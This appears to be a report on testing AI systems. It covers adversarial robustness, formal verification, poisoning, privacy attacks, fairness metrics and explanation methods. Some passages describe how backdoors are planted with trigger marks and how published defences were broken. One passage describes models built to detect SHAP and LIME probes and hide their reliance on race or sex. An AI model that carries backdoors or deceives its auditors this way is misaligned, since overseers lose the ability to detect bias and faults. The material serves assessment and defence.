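AIMOS, one of several tools the programme supplies for these tests, imitates camera vibration, electrical noise and failed sensor pixels. Industrial partners have tried the method on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual inspection. Awadid and Robert report that the partners' feedback led to improvements in AIMOS, but the results are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the method found faults that ordinary testing would have missed.

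### Searching for the worst case

Suppose one in a million small changes to an image makes the detector miss a pedestrian. Random noise will almost never produce that change, but an attacker can search for it. A criterion for deliberate attacks should therefore concern the worst change within a stated bound. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly whatever anyone does to them within the bound. For a model *f* and *n* test images:

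robust accuracy = (number of images *x* for which *f*(*x* + *δ*) is correct for every permitted change *δ*) / *n*

RobustBench uses the usual bound for CIFAR-10, which is 8/255. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and an attacker may change each by at most 8, which most people would barely notice.

Nobody can try every permitted change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and even if each could only rise or fall by exactly 8, the number of combinations would have 925 digits. A gradient-based test searches more efficiently by using a technique from training, but it changes the image to increase the loss and keeps the network's weights fixed. For each colour value, it calculates whether raising or lowering the value would push the model towards a mistake, takes a small step in that direction, and moves any value that has passed the bound back to it. It repeats these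 steps many times, usually from several starting points.

If the search finds a change that makes the model misclassify an image, the model is not robust on that image. A search that finds no such change may have got stuck where no small step helps, even though a very different change would have worked. Suppose a model classifies 940 of 1,000 images correctly and the search finds a mistake for 200 of those. The measured robust accuracy is then 74%. The true figure on these images can be lower but not higher, because the 200 mistakes are real and a better search might find more.

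The perturbation bound should come from the threat model. A life-size poster of a pedestrian changes thousands of pixels by far more than 8/255, so a detector with excellent robust accuracy at that bound can still make a car brake for the poster. The criterion should also state which attacks the tester used, how long they ran, and what access the tester had to the model.

### Tools for attack tests

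Access matters because a gradient-based test needs the model's internal calculations. An assessor who can only send in images and read the answers has to use slower methods, so a failed attack is weaker evidence. Five tools are in common use:

| Tool | What it does | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | Offers attacks and defences, including tests for poisoning, membership inference and extraction | Full access for gradient-based attacks; answers alone for some others |
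| Foolbox | Runs many kinds of attack with manipulated inputs | The same |
| AutoAttack | Runs a fixed set of four attacks, so that results are comparable | Full access for three attacks; the model's scores for the fourth |
| RobustBench | Ranks models by their results under AutoAttack and supplies many of them for download | Full access |
| Dioptra | Runs experiments and records them so that others can repeat them | Depends on the test |

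IBM developed the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which is now one of the Linux Foundation's AI projects. Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* (2026) reports that it has more than 55 attacks and 30 defences, and that version 1.20.1 came out in July 2025. IBM Research's *A Unified Framework for Generative AI Safety* lists support for PyTorch, TensorFlow and several libraries for other kinds of model, such as those a bank might use for credit scoring. Developers last changed the code in December 2025, according to a February 2026 copy of Good First Issue's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a security flaw in one of ART's components, where loading a manipulated model file can run an attacker's code. An assessor who tests models from unknown sources should therefore run ART on an isolated machine.

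Foolbox covers less, and its updates had become rare by the time version 3.3.4 appeared in 2024. AutoAttack's developers no longer maintain their own ranking, but RobustBench continues it and accepts stronger attacks from outsiders.

NIST's testing platform Dioptra left its trial phase in July 2024, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*. Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues (2021) explain in *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* that users can swap the data set, model, attack or defence in an experiment. According to NIST's *Dioptra* page, development continues, and version 1.1.0 automatically saves the information needed to repeat an experiment. This is useful for audits because a second assessor can rerun the first one's test, although good documentation does not make a weak attack any stronger.

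### Defences that failed stronger tests

In 2016, a defence called defensive distillation seemed to cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to under 0.5%. A year later, Carlini and Wagner attacked networks with this defence and succeeded every time. The defence had flattened the gradients that guided the earlier search for inputs the network would misclassify, but such inputs still existed.

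Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences against adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on hiding or distorting the gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then broke all thirteen defences it examined. Most of the developers had already tried attacks adapted to their own defence, so even a developer's sincere attempt to break a system is not enough to show that it is secure.

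Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 in response to this problem. They ran it on more than 50 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. Results from a fixed test are easy to compare, but developers may learn to pass it without making their models more robust. The paper *RobustBench* therefore also invites attacks adapted to the model, especially when AutoAttack outputs a warning that its result may be too high.

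In April 2026, the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classified 93.68% of unchanged images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The second-ranked model reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its extra component reduced this to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the top-ranked model had an accuracy of 75.22% on unchanged images and a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

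These are large improvements over ordinary networks, which get almost everything wrong under the same attacks. But an attacker with full access can still make the best CIFAR-10 model fail on about a quarter of images, compared with 7% for the best model under accidental corruptions. For an emergency brake, the embedding would have to compensate for these failures, for example with a radar that the attacker can't fool in the same way.

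### Proving robustness

*Formal verification* replaces the search with a calculation that covers all permitted changes at once. The verifier starts with the range of values each pixel can take and works through the network layer by layer to find the range of possible scores for each answer. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest possible score for every other answer, no permitted change can alter the answer.

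The calculated ranges are often too wide. Suppose a network subtracts a pixel's value from itself, and the value lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The result is always 0, but a program that tracks only ranges calculates a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers such errors grow until the ranges overlap and the result is inconclusive. The verifier then splits the problem into smaller cases and checks each one, which can take a very long time.

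An annual competition measures how far this works. In 2025 it had 8 teams and 16 main sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In July 2026, 13 tools tried to solve up to 3,373 problems in 24 main sets, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on six sets show how much the difficulty varies:

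| Problem set | Adjustable numbers in the network | Average time limit per problem | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 6 minutes | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
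| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Networks trained to be provable | Not stated | 6 minutes | 27 | 11 | 22 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how many problems α,β-CROWN can solve. The tool solved every problem for a network with 138 million adjustable numbers, but barely three fifths for transformers with fewer than 80,000. Some of the problems for the large network let only a single pixel change, which makes a proof much easier. The tool's developers also proposed several of the problem sets and removed easy cases from them, so the 94% doesn't estimate how often verification would work on a company's own model.

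The competition included a simplified object detector, and α,β-CROWN completed proofs for 66 of 72 images. The images measured 52 by 52 pixels, and the detector's network was much smaller than that of the original YOLO model. In another set, the verifiers had to show that an indoor robot would still recognise an object if its camera moved slightly. α,β-CROWN proved this for 93 of 100 cases, but the movements were, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than a car's camera moves whenever the engine is running.

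Verifiers can have bugs too. The judges counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner, but their check can miss errors. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 images, while the winner claimed them for 123. ACT may have been better at this task, but it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. The set's designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check.

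Proofs and attacks together can bound the true robust accuracy, because proofs give a minimum and attacks give a maximum. One CIFAR-10 network in Ladner and colleagues' report classified 57.19% of ordinary images correctly. For perturbations of up to 8/255, a verifier proved robustness for 35.49% of the test images and ran out of time on another 1.34%. If the verifier made no errors, the true robust accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83%.

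A buyer could therefore choose between a model with a proven robustness of 35% and the leading RobustBench model, whose measured robustness of 74% is unproven. The unproven model is probably the better choice, since undiscovered attacks would have to more than halve its measured robustness for the proven one to do better. A proof is more attractive for a small network with few inputs, such as one that estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts, where the proven property can be the one engineers care about.

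### Randomized smoothing

For networks too large to verify, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) offers a different guarantee. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the model's most frequent answer. A small deliberate change to the image has little effect on the result because the added noise is much larger.

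Let σ be the strength of the noise, pA the probability of the most common answer, and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change smaller than the following radius can alter the vote:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

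To compare a change with this radius, a tester puts the colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, squares the change in each value, adds the squares and takes the square root. If a sticker covers 10 by 10 pixels and changes each of their 300 colour values by 0.5, the size of the change is √75, or about 8.7. The guarantee doesn't cover this change because it is more than 13 times the radius. If an attacker spreads a change equal to the radius, 0.64, evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each colour value moves by less than half of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

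The radius also doesn't cover large changes to many pixels, such as those caused by fog or a rotated camera. It applies to one image at a time and only to the system that takes the vote, so a developer who ships the original model without the noise has no guarantee. It also doesn't show that the answer is right, because a model can give the same wrong answer everywhere within the radius.

The probabilities are estimates. Cohen and colleagues calculated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a guarantee was false. Bennaceur and colleagues measured 5.62 milliseconds per image for their pedestrian detector, so 100,000 runs in sequence would take more than nine minutes. A developer would therefore compute radii for test images in advance rather than in a moving car. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes images harder to recognise. Cohen and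 colleagues could guarantee the right answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the images they tested from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

### Poisoned data, leaked records and copied models

A model that withstands manipulated images can still be insecure. Article 15 of the AI Act also lists poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality, and each needs its own test.

**Poisoning.** An attacker who can add to the training data may plant a *backdoor*, so that the model works normally except when an image contains a certain mark, which triggers an answer the attacker chose. Ordinary test images don't contain the mark, so accuracy on them doesn't reveal the backdoor. To test a training process, the tester adds a known number of harmless poisoned examples, trains a trial model, and measures how often the mark triggers the chosen answer. A criterion could be that this happens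 in at most 1% of cases when 0.5% of the training data is poisoned, with no loss of accuracy on normal images.

Testing a finished model from a supplier is harder, because the tester doesn't know what would trigger a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor that no practical test of the model's answers will find. Buyers therefore have to rely more on records of where the model and its data came from.

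In a **membership inference** attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. For the bank's credit model, this could reveal that someone once took out a loan. Models often make more confident predictions on records they were trained on, and the test exploits this difference.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of privacy risk. Suppose a tester has 10,000 people who were in the training data and 10,000 who were not. An attack correctly identifies 100 people who were in the data, wrongly identifies one who was not, and assumes that everyone else was not in the data. It is right for only 50.5% of people, hardly better than a coin toss, but 100 people have almost certainly lost their privacy. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends reporting the true-positive rate at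 a very low false-positive rate. In this example, the true-positive rate is 1% at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, which is a hundred times better than guessing.

For this risk, a proof can cover what people actually care about. *Differential privacy* is a training method that adds noise to limit the influence of any single record. Its parameter ε gives a bound that holds for every possible attack, apart from a small allowance δ:

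true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.27% of the people in the data. With ε = 8, that limit rises to nearly 100%, so a developer who advertises differential privacy should state ε. Smaller values of ε usually make the model less accurate.

In an **extraction** attack, a competitor can send a model many inputs, record the answers and use them to train a copy. An attacker who can't see inside the original can also use the copy to prepare manipulated inputs in private. The tester builds such a copy with a fixed number of queries and measures how often it agrees with the original on new cases. This agreement rate needs a baseline, because the bank's model approved 8,000 of 10,000 past loans, and a "copy" that approves everyone would already agree with it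 on 80% of them. Query limits slow down copying, but attackers may spread their queries over many accounts, so the criterion should allow for that.

### What ISO/IEC 24029 asks for

The international standards series on the robustness of neural networks accepts both attack tests and proofs. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, classifies the methods as statistical, formal or empirical. It describes a general sequence in which the tester sets robustness goals, plans and runs the tests, and interprets the results. As a technical report, it contains no binding requirements.

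The second part, from 2023, explains how to choose and use formal methods. It covers four kinds of property: whether an answer stays the same throughout a range of inputs, how much it changes when the input changes, which inputs influence it most, and whether a system can reach a given state. Neither part specifies how large a disturbance a model must withstand or what share of its answers must stay correct. A developer who follows the series must still take the bound from the risk assessment, and an assessor should check that this bound includes the fog, stickers and posters the car could meet.

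## Can fairness and explainability be reduced to numbers?

People disagree about what a fairness test should count. In robustness testing, they may disagree about how much fog a detector must cope with, but they agree that missing a pedestrian is a mistake. Some want fixed fairness metrics and thresholds, so that a regulator can compare two banks and no developer can pick whichever metric its model passes. Others think that choosing a metric is a moral and legal judgement, which no tool can make. There is a similar dispute about explanations, because one that helps an engineer may be useless to someone who was refused a loan.

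### Three definitions of fairness

Suppose a bank's model flags applicants it expects to default, and the bank refuses them. Three common definitions compare what happens in two groups:

- **Demographic parity:** the model flags the same share of each group, whatever would have happened to the loans.
- **Equal error rates** (also known as equalized odds): the model wrongly flags the same share of those who would repay, and overlooks the same share of those who would default. These shares are the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR).
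- **Predictive parity:** a flag is equally reliable in each group. The share of flagged people who would really default is the positive predictive value (PPV).

All three sound reasonable, but they conflict when one group defaults more often than the other. Take 1,000 applicants from each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 400 | 200 |
| Would repay | 600 | 800 |
| Rightly flagged | 320 | 160 |
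| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 40 |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| FNR | 20% | 20% |
| FPR | 13.3% | 5% |

The model satisfies predictive parity and overlooks the same share of defaulters in both groups. Yet people in group A who would repay are almost three times as likely to be refused as those in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula behind this, where *p* is the share of the group that would default:

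FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If the positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) are the same in both groups but the default rate *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ too. The bank could equalise the false positive rates at 10% and leave the FNR at 20%, but then 84% of flagged people in group A would default, compared with 67% in group B. Even a perfectly accurate model would violate demographic parity, because it would flag 40% of group A and 20% of group B.

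Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates and the same PPV and FNR for both groups, the formula gives a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

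*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for models that output a probability. It considered three conditions: scores are calibrated in every group, people who would default have the same average score in each group, and so do people who would repay. A model can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. The result also applies to human decision-makers, so going back to loan officers would not avoid the problem.

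Kleinberg and colleagues showed that approximate fairness runs into the same conflict, but a criterion that tolerates a small gap can still be met when default rates differ somewhat. If the PPV is 80% and the FNR 20% in both groups, default rates of 20% and 28% produce false positive rates less than three points apart. The bank in the assessment catalogue example can tolerate a much smaller difference in default rates, because only 24% of the borrowers its model would refuse defaulted. If PPV and FNR were equal for women and men there, default rates of 8% and 9.4% would push the gap in false positive rates above three points. An assessor should do this calculation before accepting a conflict between fairness definitions as an excuse.

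### What the fairness tools compute

*Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023) describes a free software library that began at Microsoft. The user supplies the true outcomes, the model's predictions and each person's group. Fairlearn computes a metric, such as the error rate, for each group and reports the differences or ratios between groups. It can also compare several models on both accuracy and fairness.

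IBM's AI Fairness 360 needs much the same data, but the user must also specify which group is privileged. It offers more than 70 metrics, some of which measure whether the model treats similar individuals alike. Both tools can also alter a model. Fairlearn, for example, can set a separate threshold for each group to equalise error rates. The bank would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their sex, which may be illegal.

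A single figure from these tools can mislead. In Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, an example with 18 people in three groups gives an equalized odds difference of 1.0, the worst possible value. That value comes from only three people. In one group, the model selected both of the people it should have rejected, and in another, it rejected the only person it should have rejected.

Someone also has to decide which groups to compare. Fairlearn cites a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, when men were more likely than women to get in. Women tended to apply to more competitive departments, and only four of 85 departments showed a bias against them. Whether to judge the university on its overall admissions or department by department depends on what one thinks it was responsible for. Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* also recommends checking combinations such as black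 women, though smaller groups make chance differences more likely.

The outcome data used to test fairness can also be wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a program that selected American patients for extra care. It was less likely to select black patients than equally sick white patients because it predicted the cost of treatment, and the health system spent less on black patients. A fairness test that used cost as the true outcome would have missed this. In the COMPAS data, heavier policing of black neighbourhoods could explain part of the difference in base rates.

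### When nobody has recorded the group

The bank can't make any of these group comparisons unless it knows who belongs to which group. Many companies don't record ethnic origin or disability, and people may have good reasons not to disclose them. The amended AI Act lets more companies use such data to correct bias, but that doesn't help if nobody has collected the data.

Employers in the United States may soon have less demographic data about their workers. Private employers with at least 100 employees have had to report their workforce by job category, race and sex each year. On 9 November 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sent the White House a final rule for review that would abolish these reports, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026). Some states have their own reporting rules, and employers can still keep the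 records voluntarily.

A tester can guess applicants' groups from their names or addresses, but wrong guesses usually make the measured gap between groups smaller than the real one. Suppose two groups are the same size, their refusal rates differ by 10 points, and the tester assigns 80% of each group correctly. If the wrong guesses are unrelated to the refusals, the measured gap is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. The model would then pass a test that allows a gap of 7 points, although its real gap is 10. Asking a random sample of applicants to state their group voluntarily would be better, although those who answer may differ from those who don't.

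### The four-fifths rule

The best-known fairness threshold comes from hiring guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. An employer who interviews 50% of male applicants and 38% of female applicants has a ratio of 0.76, below the 0.8 threshold.

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces the 80% threshold to California in 1972. By one participant's account, it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. It was meant to help agencies decide which cases to investigate when statistical tests were hard to carry out. US courts give more weight to statistical significance, and an employer can still defend a practice as necessary for the business.

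The four-fifths rule can be both too strict and too lax. If a company hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio of women's to men's hiring rates is 0.6 and the company fails, although picking eight of the 20 applicants at random would yield three or fewer women about a third of the time. If it hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84 and the company passes, although chance can't plausibly explain the gap. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) calls the rule a crude test and stresses that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination.

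The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. If a bank approves 95% of men and 90% of women, its approval ratio is 0.95, well above 0.8, but it refuses women twice as often as men (10% compared with 5%).

Software has spread the rule far beyond hiring. Watkins and Chen found that six of seven fairness toolkits they surveyed in 2022, including AI Fairness 360, suggested an 80% threshold. Another toolkit, Aequitas, even applied it to error rates. Fairlearn was the exception, but one data scientist who found no threshold there took the 80% from AI Fairness 360. People evidently want a number, and may borrow an unsuitable one if their tool doesn't supply one that fits.

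The rule may soon lose its official basis. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 the EEOC submitted a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its guidelines. These probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact. The withdrawal would not by itself end employers' liability under the Civil Rights Act, so they would still need some way to tell whether a gap matters.

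### Choosing a metric in finance

DIN, the German standards organisation, standardises how financial companies choose a fairness metric, not the metric itself. Its DIN SPEC 91512, *Fairness of AI-based applications in the financial sector* (2025), is based on the view that no universal definition of fairness is possible. A company has to justify which concept of equality it applies and how it measures equality. It also has to consider whether the effort is proportionate, what it will do with the results, and when unequal treatment is acceptable.

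The document uses assurance cases for this, which work like safety cases. One of its two examples is credit checks for small loans, where a company's case might look like this:

- **Claim:** creditworthy women and men have a similar chance of getting a loan.
- **Argument:** a wrongful refusal does the most harm to applicants, so the company compares how often it refuses people who would repay.
- **Evidence:** the two rates on recent loans, with their margins of error.
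- **Doubt:** the company doesn't know whether the people it refused in the past would have repaid.

The other example is sanctions screening, in which a bank compares customers' names with lists of sanctioned people and then decides which matches are false alarms. Hardly any customers are actually on a list, so equal treatment here mostly concerns who is affected by false alarms. Someone whose name is common in a sanctioned country may have payments held up repeatedly. The bank might therefore compare false positive rates across groups. Requiring it to find the same share of sanctioned people in every group would make little sense.

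DIN limits these examples to systems that sort cases into classes, and to measures that compare groups. They cover the bank's decision to grant or refuse a loan, but not an interest rate based on the predicted risk. They also don't cover chatbots or the question of whether two similar individuals get similar treatment. The document doesn't explain how to correct an unfair model either.

### Explanations for different readers

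Transparency is even harder to quantify, because the word covers several tasks. In the proceedings edited by Görge and colleagues, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compare the dimensions of transparency in standards, guidelines and the AI Act. For an assessment, it helps to separate documentation, explanations for users and explanations for experts.

Documentation is the easiest to check. An assessor can use a checklist to see whether the bank has recorded where its data came from, which model version it uses and how often the model is wrong. The assessor can also ask another engineer to reproduce a result from the documents alone.

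Users need an explanation they can act on. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data were used, and that a complex formula is not enough. The company could, for example, explain how different data would have changed the result.

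Experts want to know what the model relies on so that they can find faults, such as the ship classifier's reliance on waves. They often use software that assigns each input a share of the credit for a prediction.

### How SHAP and LIME work

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a method for dividing winnings among players in a game. Suppose the average applicant has a predicted default risk of 10%, and one applicant with a low income and high debts has a risk of 30%. SHAP has to divide the extra 20 points between the two causes. Suppose the model would predict 16% from the income alone and 18% from the debts alone:

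| Order | Credit to income | Credit to debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debts | 6 points | 14 points |
| Debts first, then income | 12 points | 8 points |
| Average | 9 points | 11 points |

The shares always add up to the full difference. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations to try, so the software usually tries only a sample of them or uses a shortcut that suits the model.

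Most models can't make a prediction from an applicant's income alone, so SHAP has to fill in the missing inputs, often with values from other applicants. This can produce unrealistic combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Drawing the missing values only from similar applicants avoids this, but it changes how much of the prediction SHAP attributes to each input and can give credit to an input the model never uses.

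LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes many altered copies of a case and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple formula to these predictions, giving more weight to copies close to the original. If the formula shows the predicted risk rising steeply with debts, LIME reports debts as important. The result depends on how the user defines "close" and may change when the software generates new copies.

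### Do the explanations describe the model?

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model does, and testers can measure this to some extent:

- **Deletion:** remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, and check whether the prediction changes more than when random inputs are removed. The altered cases may be unlike anything the model was trained on, which can distort the result.
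- **Planted causes:** train a model to rely on a known feature, such as a mark in the corner of an image, and check whether the explanation finds it.
- **Randomisation:** replace the model's learned weights with random numbers. The explanation should change, since the model no longer knows anything.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) randomised a model's weights to test methods that highlight the parts of an image most important to the model's output. Some methods produced almost the same picture as before. They were mainly outlining edges in the image, which looked convincing because objects have edges.

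Methods for explaining a model's output can contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues compared several in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had met this problem at work and had no principled way to resolve it. A bank could therefore try several methods and show the assessor only an explanation that doesn't list sex among the important inputs.

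A model can even be built to mislead a particular explanation method. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that used race or sex to decide real cases. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered copies of cases, which look different from real ones, so the models could detect the copies and apply a harmless rule to them. LIME then reported the harmless rule. SHAP was harder to fool, but it could still be misled. Pachl, Langer and colleagues discuss such security problems in a paper in the proceedings mentioned above. An assessor who suspects deception should compare outcomes for real applicants across groups, because this technique doesn't hide them.

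### Do they help people decide?

Even a faithful explanation may not improve anyone's decisions. The paper that introduced LIME reported an encouraging experiment with a deliberately bad classifier, which told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten of 27 students trusted the classifier before seeing explanations, and only three did afterwards. But the students were judging a model with one conspicuous fault, so the experiment did not test whether explanations improve decisions people make with a model's help.

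Results are worse when people decide individual cases. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. When the clinicians also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the improvement could easily be due to chance.

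In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law school admission questions with an AI's advice. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and they did no better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Simpler models don't always help either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people who could see how a model calculated apartment prices were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

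These experiments at least show that usefulness can be measured. A bank that relies on employees to overturn wrongful refusals could give them past cases with known outcomes, show explanations to half of the employees, and count how many wrongful refusals each group catches. It could also test whether applicants understand what would have changed the decision. Asking people whether they found an explanation helpful is not enough, because a convincing explanation of a wrong decision would also score well.

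### What can be measured and what must be argued

Supporters of fixed metrics can accept that the definitions conflict and still object to leaving the choice of metric to developers. Northpointe and ProPublica each had a definition that supported its own conclusion, and a company with 70 metrics to choose from will probably find one it passes. A regulator could require every lender to publish the same few metrics for the same groups, and set a limit on one of them. The limit might be imperfect, but customers could compare lenders, and voters could complain to the people who set the limit.

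The best argument against reducing fairness to a number is that the same error does different harm in different settings. A wrong high-risk rating can keep a defendant in jail, but it may bring someone extra help where courts use the rating to offer support. One metric is unlikely to suit both uses. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and a regulator who sets a metric also makes an ethical choice.

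This reply works against a universal metric, but not against one fixed for a single use, such as small consumer loans. There, fixing a few metrics seems better than letting each bank choose, provided that the regulator explains the choice and banks can add others. In both fairness and explainability, much of the work can then be measurement:

| What can be measured | What must be argued |
|---|---|
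| Selection and error rates in each group, with their margins of error | Which groups to compare, and which errors matter most |
| How far one definition has to give way for another | Which one should give way |
| Whether a gap is larger than chance would explain | How large a gap is acceptable |
| How well predictions match the recorded outcomes | Whether those outcomes are themselves fair |
| Whether an explanation matches the model and helps people find errors | What a person affected by a decision is entitled to know |

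## Do the methods carry over to language models and agents?

Assessors of a chatbot can still identify harms, derive criteria from them and test whether the system meets those criteria. But most of the metrics for detectors and credit models don't fit free text, and test results depend much more on how someone scores the replies. The bank's credit model gives each applicant one number, and the bank eventually learns who repaid, but a chatbot replies in free text to anything a user types, and nobody may ever notice that a reply was wrong.

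Suppose a town's building office runs a chatbot that answers residents' questions about permits. For each question, a search program looks for relevant passages in the town's regulations. The system sends these passages to a language model along with the question and standing instructions, and the model writes the answer. Developers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*.

### What makes these systems harder to test

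Testers can't list everything residents will ask a chatbot, as they can list the kinds of weather a car may meet. Residents may write in different languages, with different misunderstandings and after different earlier messages. The office's past correspondence is a good start, but people ask a chatbot things they would never ask an official.

A question can also have many correct answers. Suppose sheds of up to 30 cubic metres need no permit, and a user asks whether a shed below that limit needs one. A plain "no" is correct, and so is a paragraph that cites the regulation and explains how to measure the volume. A program that compares answers word for word with a single reference answer would reject at least one of them.

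The chatbot may also answer the same question correctly today and wrongly tomorrow, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. If it gets a question wrong one time in ten, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, and ten runs will miss it 35% of the time. But asking 100 questions 30 times each still tests only 100 questions, just as SMIRK's thousands of test images showed only two different figures.

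The office probably rents its language model from a supplier, who may change it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) originally reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% within three months. Narayanan and Kapoor then pointed out that all the test numbers were prime. The older version labelled almost every number prime and the newer one almost none, so neither could tell primes from other numbers. The supplier had changed the model's behaviour, but the test could not show whether the model had become worse.

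Customers can at least ask which model they are using. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries and the European Commission have agreed on minimum contents for a parts list of an AI system, according to IT-Administrator's *G7 fordert mehr Einblick in KI-Systeme*. The list includes the model's name, its version and a *hash*, a code computed from the model file that changes if anyone alters the file. An office with its own copy of the model can check the hash. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the office has to trust the stated version and regularly repeat a fixed set of tests.

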